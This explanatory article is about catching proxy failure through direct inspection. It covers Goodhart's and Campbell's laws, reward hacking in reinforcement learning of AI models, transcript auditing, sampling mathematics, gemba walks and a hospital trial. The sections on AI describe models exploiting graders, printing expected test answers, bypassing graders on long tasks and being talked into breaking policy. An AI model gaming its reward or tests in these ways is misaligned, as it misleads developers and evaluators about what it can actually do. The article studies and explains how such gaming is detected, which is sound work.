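# Direct inspection of behaviour: how going to see the work, and reading what AI systems did, catches failures that average scores hide

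## What an average score hides and what inspection can show

Direct inspection means looking at individual cases of a behaviour rather than at a summary or report of it. A factory manager does this by standing beside a machine and watching the operator, and an assessor does it by posing as an ordinary customer in a shop and writing down what happens. In artificial intelligence (AI), researchers usually do it by reading the written record of what a model did on a task from start to finish. Inspection takes longer than looking up a number, but people do it because a number can look good when the work behind it is poor.

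Most such numbers are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of the outcome they want. Test scores stand in for education, and the share of programming exercises a model passes stands in for its programming skill. Some gap between a proxy and the outcome is unavoidable. Academic journals, for example, would like to know whether a study will replicate, but they have to decide whether to accept it before that information exists, as *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out. A standardized test can include only so many questions. An aggregate metric, such as a pass rate or an average wait, loses further detail by combining many cases into one number.

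Proxy failure occurs when a proxy improves, or stays good, while the outcome it stands for does not. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) use the term for a pattern that other fields call goal displacement, the cobra effect, the McNamara fallacy, Goodhart's law or Campbell's law.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

As an economist at the Bank of England, Charles Goodhart helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used the work as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, but within a couple of years it had broken down. Similar estimates failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that, oddly, the measure of money that failed worst was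 almost always the one that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia, he wrote that when a government tries to rely on a statistical regularity "for control purposes, that regularity will collapse".

In 1997, Marilyn Strathern wrote the version of Goodhart's law that most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart credits her in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), and adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may be lenient about manipulation when they notice it.

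The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from studies of public programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (2011, a reprint of a 1976 paper), he argues that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell illustrates both effects with police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solve. Officers left complaints unrecorded, which made the figure misleading. Burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to additional unsolved burglaries, some of which they had probably not committed, so the pressure made sentencing less just as well.

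Goodhart's and Campbell's laws are empirical claims, not theorems. Goodhart describes limited empirical observation, and Campbell calls his own evidence predominantly anecdotal. Neither man rejects measurement. Campbell thinks achievement tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value when the scores become the goal of teaching.

### How reinforcement learning turns a score into behaviour

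With AI systems, the training procedure itself can put pressure on a proxy. Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), it needs a base model, a reward function that converts an output into a number, and prompts that set the tasks.

In a typical round of training, the model attempts each task several times. Each complete attempt is called a run, or rollout. The reward function scores every run, for instance with 1 if the model's program passes a set of tests and 0 if it does not. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable, and the next round starts from the adjusted model. The test writers' intentions affect training only through the score.

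An average score can hide reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a program might recognise the test inputs and print the expected answers without computing them. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes the true reward R, which reflects what the designers want but which they often cannot compute, from the proxy reward R̂, which is used in training. It defines reward hacking as what occurs when a model trained to maximise R̂ learns to exploit loopholes in R̂ rather than to solve the task that R measures.

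Some invented figures show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model attempts the task honestly in 90% of its runs and uses an exploit in 10%. Honest attempts pass half the time and the exploit always passes, so the pass rate is 55%. Suppose each round of training also makes an approach more or less common in proportion to its average reward. The exploit earns twice as much reward as honest work, so the odds of exploiting, initially 1:9, double every round. After four rounds, the model exploits in 64% of its runs. The pass rate has risen to 82%, but the share of runs that pass honestly has fallen from 45% to 18%. Anyone who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress. Actual training is messier, because honest attempts usually improve too, and an exploit has to occur at least occasionally before training can reinforce it.

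The same mechanism applies to traits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe it with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes a population. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is proportional to the covariance between that trait and fitness. In training, reward takes the place of fitness, so a trait spreads if the outputs that show it happen to score above average. In the paper's experiments on language models, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

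There is less evidence that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common in practice. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites one benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, against 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant of it trained with reinforcement learning. Because the comparison covers only one family of models and one set of tasks, the survey treats it as suggestive.

### Why the total cannot reveal its parts

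A pass rate adds together two things that matter very differently:

pass rate = (genuine passes + exploited passes) / all tasks

Consider an invented example in which two models each attempt 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Genuine passes | Exploited passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 690 | 10 | 70% |
| B | 400 | 300 | 70% |

A dashboard shows only the last column, where the models are equal. If someone closed the loopholes and the models then failed the tasks they had passed by exploiting them, A would score 69% and B 40%.

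Collecting more data of the same kind does not show how many passes were genuine. Running ten times as many tasks would measure the 70% more precisely, but that figure would still be the sum of two unknowns, the genuine passes and the false ones. Breaking the result down by subject or difficulty produces smaller totals with the same problem. Someone has to open individual runs and decide which passes were genuine, and how many runs to open is a question of sampling.

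The ambiguity can be large. The independent evaluator METR (2026) estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half its attempts, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

A second metric can at least show that something may be wrong. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 26 long engineering tasks and graded the solutions both on cases that the models could test against and on hidden ones. Scores on the hidden cases were 18 points lower on average. Either exploits or honest solutions that generalise badly can produce such a gap, so Cole and colleagues also audited the record of every run. When they gave zero to runs in which a model had intentionally cheated, the scores of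 eight of the 2,912 trials changed, and no model's rank changed. Inspection mostly supported the leaderboard in this case, but the scores alone could not have shown that.

### What inspection adds

An auditor of AI systems reads the transcript of a run, which contains the messages, actions, results and, where available, the reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe its contents in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts rather than only answering. Its inputs are the task instructions, the tools it may use and any standing instructions from the developer. It then works in a loop, sometimes for thousands of steps, in which it writes some text, takes an action such as running a command or searching the web, and receives the result or an error message. The outputs are the final submission and the grade. Kirgis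 and colleagues want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision too, because graders make mistakes. The reasoning that a model writes before and between its actions is called its chain of thought, and it is particularly useful to read because an intention may appear there before any action reflects it.

A transcript shows how the model reached its result. An agent that fixed a bug may have understood the program, or it may have copied the fix from a later version left in the project's history. A pass/fail grade also gives the same result to an agent that failed because of a small syntax error and one that failed because it deleted a whole branch of the project.

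Inspection can also turn up behaviour that nobody thought to measure, because a metric counts only what its designers chose in advance. On τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents serve simulated airline customers, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash have roughly equal scores. Kirgis and colleagues found in the logs that the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy, for example by granting an undue refund, about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Once somebody has noticed such a behaviour, it can become a metric, as this one did.

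A reader also needs to see the instructions to tell whether an unusual action was a cheat, because that depends on what the instructions allowed. Similarly, a skipped step in a workplace may be negligence or a sensible response to a missing part.

Better tests help, but they are hard to rely on alone because test writers have to foresee every shortcut. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this gets harder as tasks become longer and agents more capable. When the measured result is the thing people want, it is reasonable to count a success even if the agent reached it by an unexpected route. That reasoning is much less convincing for a benchmark, which is meant to predict performance elsewhere, because a success that depends on a loophole may not carry over to settings without the loophole.

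Campbell sensibly suggests that when observers and numbers disagree, the numbers should count as suspect until someone understands why. He notes that laboratory meters often malfunction, and that people usually notice the fault because they have a sense of what the meter ought to show. But he did not think observation could replace measurement. One American evaluation planned to send five anthropologists to study a single school system for five years. They arrived after the new programme had begun and had no other system for comparison, so Campbell doubted that they could tell which of their observations were due to the programme. Close observation shows what happened in the cases observed, but finding out what would have happened otherwise usually takes a comparison.

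### Gaming, broken measurement and badly chosen targets

When an inspector finds that a number and the work do not match, there are several possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

Gaming means that a person or a model raised the score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In AI, this is called reward hacking. The resulting score is too high, and the fix is to close the loophole and stop rewarding its use. Accusations of gaming need care. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that a report of reward hacking state the rule for deciding what counted as an exploit, whether the model could see the tests, and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed.

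When measurement is broken, the instrument is at fault and the worker or model may have done nothing wrong. The score can come out too high or too low. On τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and on which more capable agents did relatively worse, which would be strange if the tasks were sound. They then had language models read the logs and checked the verdicts by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline policy agents had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading faults. These errors had made the agents look less reliable than they were. Without those tasks, the average score, which reflects how reliably an agent passes the same task five times out of five, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

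Developers now look for both undeserved passes and faulty tasks during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that examined programs that had passed their tests and withheld the reward if it found a successful hack. Other judges checked tasks that no run had solved to determine whether the task was truly hard, the requirements were incomplete, the software environment was broken or the grading was wrong.

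A badly chosen target is harder to spot, because the measurement may be accurate and everyone may be following the rules. New Zealand set a six-hour target for stays in hospital emergency departments. According to the commentary *Beyond Targets*, the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits. Yet a patient who needed attention within minutes but left after five and a half hours would still meet the target. Campbell cites an employment office that rated its staff by how many cases they handled, which led to quick, ineffective interviews. When staff were rated by how many people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases. In AI, Kirgis and colleagues report that the people who maintain software projects would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software repair. Closing loopholes would not solve this, because code can pass the tests without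 being what the maintainers want.

The boundaries between these failures are not sharp. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes rewards that encourage the wrong behaviour from environments with bugs that let an agent bypass the challenge, but acknowledges that the two overlap because the reward and the environment together define the task. The employment office could also count as a case of gaming if its staff knew the quick interviews were useless. But a wrong diagnosis can do harm. A manager who mistakes a faulty sensor for cheating will discipline the wrong people, and a developer who mistakes a faulty grader for a weak model may train the model further and teach it to satisfy the faulty grader.

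## How many cases must be read

A reader has to open individual runs to tell genuine passes from exploited ones, and can rarely open them all. The number needed depends mainly on how common the fault is. A few dozen runs are usually enough to find an exploit that occurs in one run in twenty, but finding one that occurs in one run in a thousand takes about three thousand runs.

### The chance of finding at least one bad case

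Suppose that a share p of all cases is bad. A case drawn at random is then good with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply, so n draws are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other outcome, the reader sees at least one bad case:

P(at least one bad case) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that must fall to 0.05, so the number of cases to read is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

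| Share of cases that are bad | Cases to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance of finding one in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% |
| 1% | 299 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2% |

The number of runs that must be read hardly depends on the size of the pool, unless the sample is a large part of it. If 1% of runs contain a failure, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the pool holds 100,000 runs or ten million.

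The invented models A and B both had a pass rate of 70%, or 700 passes each. Exploits produced 300 of B's passes (43%) and 10 of A's (1.4%). Someone who reads 20 random passing runs from B has about one chance in 70,000 of missing every exploit. The same amount of reading exposes A only about a quarter of the time. For a 95% chance with A, the reader would have to open about 180 of the 700 passes. (The formula gives 209, but it ignores the small advantage of never drawing the same run twice.)

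Twenty runs are enough to expose B but not to measure its share of exploited passes precisely. Such a sample usually contains between 4 and 13 exploited passes, so the reader's estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 65%. A small sample is still enough for a developer who only needs to know whether an exploit has become widespread during training.

### When the reader finds nothing

A clean sample makes high fault rates implausible, though it does not show that the fault is absent. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5% chance of occurring, so the equation is again (1 − p)^n = 0.05, this time solved for p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the limit is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

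*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a patient losing a limb or dying from a major blood-vessel injury. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

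For 20 clean cases, the rule gives a limit of 15%, and the exact limit is 14%. A reader who found no exploits in 20 of model A's passes would have to allow for up to 97 exploited passes among the 700, and A's genuine pass rate could be as low as 60%. That is the worst case, and A has only 10 exploited passes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits in later calculations to be conservative may backfire. A developer who used 14% to forecast exploits among A's future passes would expect about ten times too many.

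The 95% level is a convention. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a collection match a description, uses 90%, so the limit becomes 2.3/n. At 99%, the limit would be 4.6/n.

A sample with no failures is stronger evidence against a common fault than against a rare one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for safety tests that count a model's harmful answers. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and its true rate of harmful answers is either 1% or 0.5%. This result is about 14 times as likely at 0.5%. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, however, a result with no harmful answers is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, which is very weak evidence. Kaur concludes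 that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### When the assumptions fail

These calculations require independent draws, a sample that represents the pool and a reader who recognises a bad case on seeing it.

Cases are not independent when a reader picks them in related groups. Suppose one task in a hundred has a loophole, and a model exploits it in every run on that task. Reading one run from each of 300 tasks gives a 95% chance of finding the exploit. Reading five runs from each of 60 tasks takes just as long, but the chance drops to 45% because the last four runs on each task add nothing.

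Real exploits do cluster. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 20 very long programming tasks, with five attempts at each, for a total of 1,300 runs. An audit that used a language model as judge found that 10.2% of the runs ended in a submission with a clear attempt to bypass the grader. Among the models with 200 runs each, the rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a sample of one model's runs would have been a poor guide to the other's. A random sample of all 1,300 runs would have given a fair estimate of the rate for those runs, but a much weaker one for new tasks, because the runs cover only 20 tasks.

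Even a random sample can come from the wrong pool of runs. The defences in *SWE-Marathon* caught all 132 of the bypasses that the audit found, and none earned a pass, so someone who read only passing runs would have missed them all. Passing runs are enough to estimate how many passes are false, but estimating how often models try to cheat requires reading failed runs too. Readers can also bias a sample unintentionally, for example by skipping the longest transcripts.

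The third assumption, that the reader never misses a case, is the least realistic. If the reader catches only a share r of real cases (the reader's recall), the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − rp)^n. At a rate of 1%, a reader with 50% recall needs to read 598 cases instead of 299. If the reader does not know a trick exists, or it leaves no trace in the transcript, recall for that trick is zero and more reading will not help.

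Rarity itself can lower recall. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments where people search images for a target, making targets rarer has raised the share missed from 10% to 30–40% or more. Radiologists and airport screeners show a similar pattern. Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a target, but *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention.

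Adding readers does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly increased the misses, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most of the voters make. In a later field experiment, people missed fewer cancerous images when half of the images they received feedback on were cancerous, instead of a fifth. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among the real ones improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen.

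It is unclear how far this carries over to transcripts. The experiments used images, not transcripts. Caruso and colleagues also cite several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, which transcript readers often never find out.

### Random, targeted and stratified reading

Choosing runs at random gives each one the same chance of being read, as the formula requires. When faults are rare, however, the reader spends most of the time on runs with nothing wrong.

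Targeted reading starts with the runs that look suspicious. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests opening successes that took surprisingly few steps, extreme scores, and cases in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Keyword searches are quick but miss relevant messages. When a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, Dubois and colleagues searched its messages for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" to see whether it was refusing. The search found a few refusals but missed others that the model had worded differently.

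Programs can also be used to select which cases a person reads. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, people reviewed a solution if it triggered one of the automated checks, which included hidden tests, a search for edited test files and language-model judges. People still had to review these solutions because automated readers raise false alarms.

Targeted reading finds more faults per hour, but it cannot show how common they are. Suppose a search for unusually fast successes selects 50 of model A's 700 passes, including 6 of the 10 exploited ones. Someone who reads those 50 will find all six, while 50 random passes would contain fewer than one exploit on average. But 12% of the selected runs are exploits, compared with 1.4% of all passes, and the reader does not know that four more exist.

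Stratified reading can supply the missing estimate. The reader divides the pool into groups, draws at random within each, and weights each group's result by its size. The reader might open all 50 fast successes and 100 random runs from the other 650. If one of those 100 is an exploit, it represents 6.5 runs, so the estimated total is 12.5, or 1.8% of all passes. If none is, the larger group could still contain up to about 20 exploits by the rule of three, so the total is probably between 6 and 26. Dubois and colleagues likewise advise users of automated scanners to read some of the runs the scanner did not flag.

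A more flexible method draws suspicious cases more often and gives them proportionally less weight. Every case must keep some chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines this weighting with stratification to estimate the error rates of image classifiers and other models. For a classifier that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 checked cases gave an estimate whose average squared error was about a ninth of that from random sampling. The gain depends on suspicion being a reasonable guide to where the mistakes are. On a small set of breast-cancer data, weighting by a poor score did slightly worse than random sampling, although adding strata more than made up for the loss.

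A small sample of cases labelled by people can also correct the estimate from an automated judge that was run on every case. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a test on 568 conversations with AI agents, in which the judge's labels put the share with a security risk at about 65.5%, compared with 52.5% from expert labels. The proposed correction uses expert labels for only 100 of the conversations. In its simplest form, the analyst measures the judge's average error on those 100 and subtracts it from the judge's overall figure.

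### Acceptance sampling

Factories worked out much of this a century ago. At the Bell telephone system, Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to protect buyers from bad batches at the lowest inspection cost. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, in a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, the US military applied acceptance sampling to bullets during the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, and shipping them untested could have been disastrous in battle.

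In the basic procedure, an inspector draws n pieces at random from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, give an example with a batch of 1,000. The buyer wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 3% of the pieces are defective, a chance known as the consumer's risk. Normally only 0.45% are defective. The producer's risk is the chance that a batch of this normal quality fails the sample and needs a full check. All three of these plans give the buyer the same protection:

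| Sample size | Defects allowed | Producer's risk | Average pieces inspected per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The first plan applies the detection formula. If 3% of pieces are bad, 75 draws have about a 90% chance of including a defect. But the plan also rejects more than a quarter of normal batches, and the extra checking makes it the most expensive of the three.

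A developer could treat each batch of training runs in the same way and decide in advance how many exploited passes in a sample should trigger a review of the grader. As in the factory, the sample would be used to choose an action, not to estimate quality. Two of Dodge and Romig's conditions are harder to meet with transcripts. Their mathematics assumes that the inspector never overlooks a defect, which is more plausible for someone using a gauge than for someone reading thousands of lines of commands. They also intended sampling for cases where a few defects can be tolerated, and noted that vital characteristics may require checking every piece.

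### What the reading costs

The total reading time is the number of cases times the minutes per case. At ten minutes each, the 299 runs needed for a fault rate of 1% take about 50 hours, a little over one person's working week. A rate of 0.1% takes about 500 hours, or three months. Having more than one person review each run independently multiplies the time. *BenchShield* (2026) started from more than 31,000 runs and kept 456, with three people reviewing each. At ten minutes per review, that would take 228 hours.

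Reading a run from a long task can take far more than ten minutes. The models in *SWE-Marathon* produced an average of about 148,000 tokens, or word fragments, per run. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading one run in full would take more than seven hours, and reading 299 would take more than a working year. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some transcripts in full and only the beginning and end of others. Skimming can be worthwhile even if it misses some faults, because a reader who takes a third of the time and catches half as many faults in each run still finds 50% more per hour. But anyone who reads only beginnings and endings will miss an exploit that appears only in the middle, however many runs they open.

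## Managers going to see the work: gemba walks and walking around

Most workplaces have no equivalent of a transcript, so a manager who wants to see individual cases has to go where the work happens. Toyota made this a principle of its production system and called it *genchi genbutsu*, Japanese for roughly "the actual place, the actual thing". The place where the work happens is called the *gemba*, and a gemba walk is a manager's planned visit there to observe the work and ask about it.

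According to a well-known story, Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who created Toyota's production system, used to draw a chalk circle on the factory floor and tell a new graduate to stand in it and watch. If the graduate had not noticed enough when Ohno came back, they had to keep watching. The story may be apocryphal, but it conveys the idea that a manager should watch for a long time before proposing anything.

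### How a gemba walk works

The manager first chooses one process, such as packing boxes on a particular line. Before going to see it, the manager looks up the standard (the written description of how people should do the job) and the line's reported figures. Suppose the standard requires packers to weigh every box, and the reported rejection rate is 1%.

The manager watches the whole process at the line many times without interfering. Suppose the packers skip the scale whenever boxes pile up, and 6 of the 200 boxes the manager sees need repacking. If the true reject rate were the reported 1%, the manager would see 6 or more on fewer than 2% of such visits, so the reported figure is worth checking.

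The manager then asks the packers why the work differs from the standard and the figures. The scale may take half a minute to settle, or the packers may count a box as rejected only if they throw it away, which leaves repacked boxes out of the figure. Neither reason involves misconduct, and the manager would not have learned either just by watching. Packers who expect blame are less likely to explain such things, so the manager should ask about the process rather than who is at fault.

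After the visit, somebody has to take responsibility for each change, tell the packers what will happen, and go back to see whether the change worked. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, explain that the point of a gemba walk is to see problems in context, which makes them easier to solve.

On many walks, managers are looking for wasted effort, so they don't compare what they see with the reported figures. Such a walk can improve the production line without anyone learning that the reported reject rate is wrong. To expose proxy failure, a manager has to know what the figure is meant to measure and check it against what is happening.

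Management by walking around is a looser practice that began at Hewlett-Packard, where managers wandered through the workplace without a fixed route or schedule and talked to the people they met. Tom Peters and Robert Waterman popularized it in their 1982 book *In Search of Excellence*. Hewlett-Packard credited its success with the method to good listening, trust in employees and a culture where people felt comfortable raising concerns. A wandering manager may come across things nobody would have put on an agenda, but a planned walk makes it easier to compare the work with a standard and to follow up. Researchers do not strictly distinguish between the two terms, and several of the studies below use "walking around" for visits that managers scheduled in advance.

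### When someone checked the number

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, Amazon's founder recalls that in the company's early years, its figures showed that customers who phoned for help waited less than 60 seconds. Customers were complaining of longer waits, and Bezos had the same impression from phoning the line himself. During a weekly business review, while the head of customer service was defending the figure, Bezos dialled the number and everyone in the room waited in silence. He remembers the wait as "more than 10 minutes, I think".

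Other people at the meeting remembered a shorter wait. Business Insider, drawing on Brad Stone's book *The Everything Store*, puts it at around four and a half minutes. In Stone's version, Bezos asked about waiting times during the holiday season, and the head of customer service replied, without proof, that they were under a minute. The accounts differ on whether the call contradicted a measured figure or an unsupported answer.

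One call is a tiny sample, but together with the complaints it was fairly strong evidence against an average wait of under a minute. If the average had been that low, at most 22% of callers could have waited four and a half minutes or longer, because a larger share would have pushed the average above a minute even if everyone else had been answered immediately. At most 10% could have waited ten minutes or longer.

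The average could also have been correct. If nine callers in ten wait 20 seconds and the tenth waits five minutes, the average is 48 seconds, and many angry customers will still complain. Bezos thinks that when complaints and data disagree, the company is usually measuring the wrong thing rather than collecting the data badly. After the call, Amazon changed how it measured waiting times, although Bezos does not explain what had been wrong. Because he tested the service as a customer would, his call was closer to mystery shopping than to a gemba walk.

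A second case involves deliberate falsification. *On the Frontlines* (Shams, 2026) describes an audit of a factory owned by a multinational consumer goods company. The factory had ageing machines and unskilled workers, yet it reported waste below 2% and overall equipment effectiveness above 85%. Overall equipment effectiveness combines how much of the planned time the machines run, how fast they run and how much of their output is good. The company regarded the factory as a model, promoted several of its team leaders and had them train people at other plants.

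Internal auditors then read the machines' automatic logs, which showed waste of 5–8%. If the other inputs to the effectiveness figure were right, that much waste would have lowered a reported 85% to about 80–82%. The production team replied that the logs were defective and only their hand-entered figures were correct. But they could not say whether they had told the manufacturer about the supposed defect, and there were no recent calibration records for the waste sensors. Their bonuses depended on the effectiveness figure. An investigation concluded that nine employees had taken part in fraud and collusion.

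The auditors found the discrepancy by comparing two sets of records, not by watching the line, so this case is not a success for going to the shop floor. A visitor would have had to count a few hundred items to tell 2% waste from 6%, and the count would have covered only one shift. The quality-control staff, who were supposed to oversee production, could not have made the auditors' comparison because they had no access to the machine logs.

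Observation may have mattered more for another finding. Three machines that were not supposed to be running had been producing waste for up to six hours a day, and their production logs had been wiped. Shams does not explain how the auditors learned of this, but anyone on the factory floor could have seen that the machines were on. Shams also changed details of the case to protect the company, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern.

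Walks are best at catching faults that are always present. In one hospital that Tucker and Singer studied, senior managers noticed that the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at once, which delayed patients' care. The chief operating officer said it seemed a little thing until you saw the nurses doing it. Almost any visit would have revealed the problem, but performance figures probably would not have. Occasional errors, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, are much harder to catch because a short visit covers so few cases.

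### A randomised trial in hospitals

Many hospitals in the United States and Britain adopted management by walking around after one healthcare system reported that it had improved staff attitudes to safety. But hospitals that choose such a programme may have unusually keen managers, so their success is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Tucker and Singer therefore chose the hospitals for their study at random.

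They drew a sample of 92 American acute-care hospitals, balanced by size and region, and then drew 24 of these to run the programme. The other 68 were controls. Twenty of the 24 completed the programme. Of the other four, one went out of business, one was bought by another company, and two lost much of their senior management. Of the controls, 48 took part in the follow-up survey. The main comparison was between 56 work areas with the programme and 138 without it. These were operating and recovery rooms, intensive care units, emergency departments and ordinary wards.

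The programme began in January 2005 and ran for 18 months. In each work area, four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the heads of medicine and nursing, were each supposed to spend half an hour to two hours watching a different person or process. They also held a meeting where staff could describe safety problems. Managers and selected staff then reviewed the problems and decided what to do, and managers were encouraged to tell everyone else what had changed. Each cycle took about three months, and the average hospital completed one in each of four work areas.

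The visits and meetings produced a list of 1,245 safety problems. The average work area identified 19 and acted on 11. To see whether this helped, Tucker and Singer asked nurses before and after the programme whether quality and safety were improving, using four questions answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas with the programme and stayed at about 3.8 in the control areas. The fall was not statistically significant on its own. After adjusting for low starting scores, hospital size, type of work area and other differences, Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme had lowered ratings by 0.17 points. The standard error was 0.08, so the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a fall of about a third of a point. The estimated effect is small, about a quarter of the typical variation between work areas, but they had predicted that the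 programme would raise ratings.

They suspect that the managers raised expectations and then failed to meet them. In one emergency department, a manager had staff spend an entire safety meeting ranking the problems, which left no time to discuss solutions, and the department solved none of them. Another hospital required approval from its patient safety committee before anyone could start on a solution. The hospital's safety officer said that the visits had made people more aware of problems, and that this became "a bone of contention" when nothing was resolved. Greater awareness could also have lowered the ratings without care getting any worse.

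Ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of the solved problems were easy, meaning staff could fix them within 30 days. They also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems. Ratings had no clear relationship with solving the most serious problems or with the amount of money spent.

The manuscript overstates the size of both positive relationships. Each coefficient is the change in rating if a share went from 0% to 100%, but the text describes it as the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase, which is a much smaller change in the share.

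| Share that increases | Coefficient | One standard deviation | Effect stated in the text | Effect the coefficient implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems that were easy | 1.00 | 27 percentage points | 1.0 point | 0.27 points |
| Problems assigned to senior managers | 0.79 | 23 percentage points | 0.79 points | 0.18 points |

The smaller figures are also more plausible. Among the areas used for the first row, the standard deviation of the change in ratings was 0.53 points, so a full point would have been a very large effect. The gains are about 7% and 5% of the starting score, not the 26% and 21% in the manuscript.

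Both relationships are weaker evidence than the main result, because Tucker and Singer did not randomly assign hospitals to fix easy problems or to put senior managers in charge. Work areas with better morale or more capable managers may have solved more easy problems and also given higher ratings. The finding about easy problems also comes from only 24 work areas in eight hospitals.

The trial tested whether the visits led to improvement, not whether they could detect gaming, and nobody compared what the managers saw with the figures the hospitals reported. The hospitals refused to share data on safety incidents, so the trial used nurses' opinions as its outcome. Tucker and Singer defend this choice by citing studies in which nurses' views of safety were correlated with mortality and readmissions. They also analysed clinical results that later became public, but found no significant relationships.

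### Other evidence on visits

An earlier randomised trial, *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005), found no overall effect. It assigned 23 units of one teaching hospital to receive visits or not. An executive visited each chosen unit about once a month for three months and spent 30 to 60 minutes asking staff about recent near misses and likely causes of harm. Afterwards, nurses in the visited units gave safety an average score of 78.3 out of 100, compared with 77.9 in the other units.

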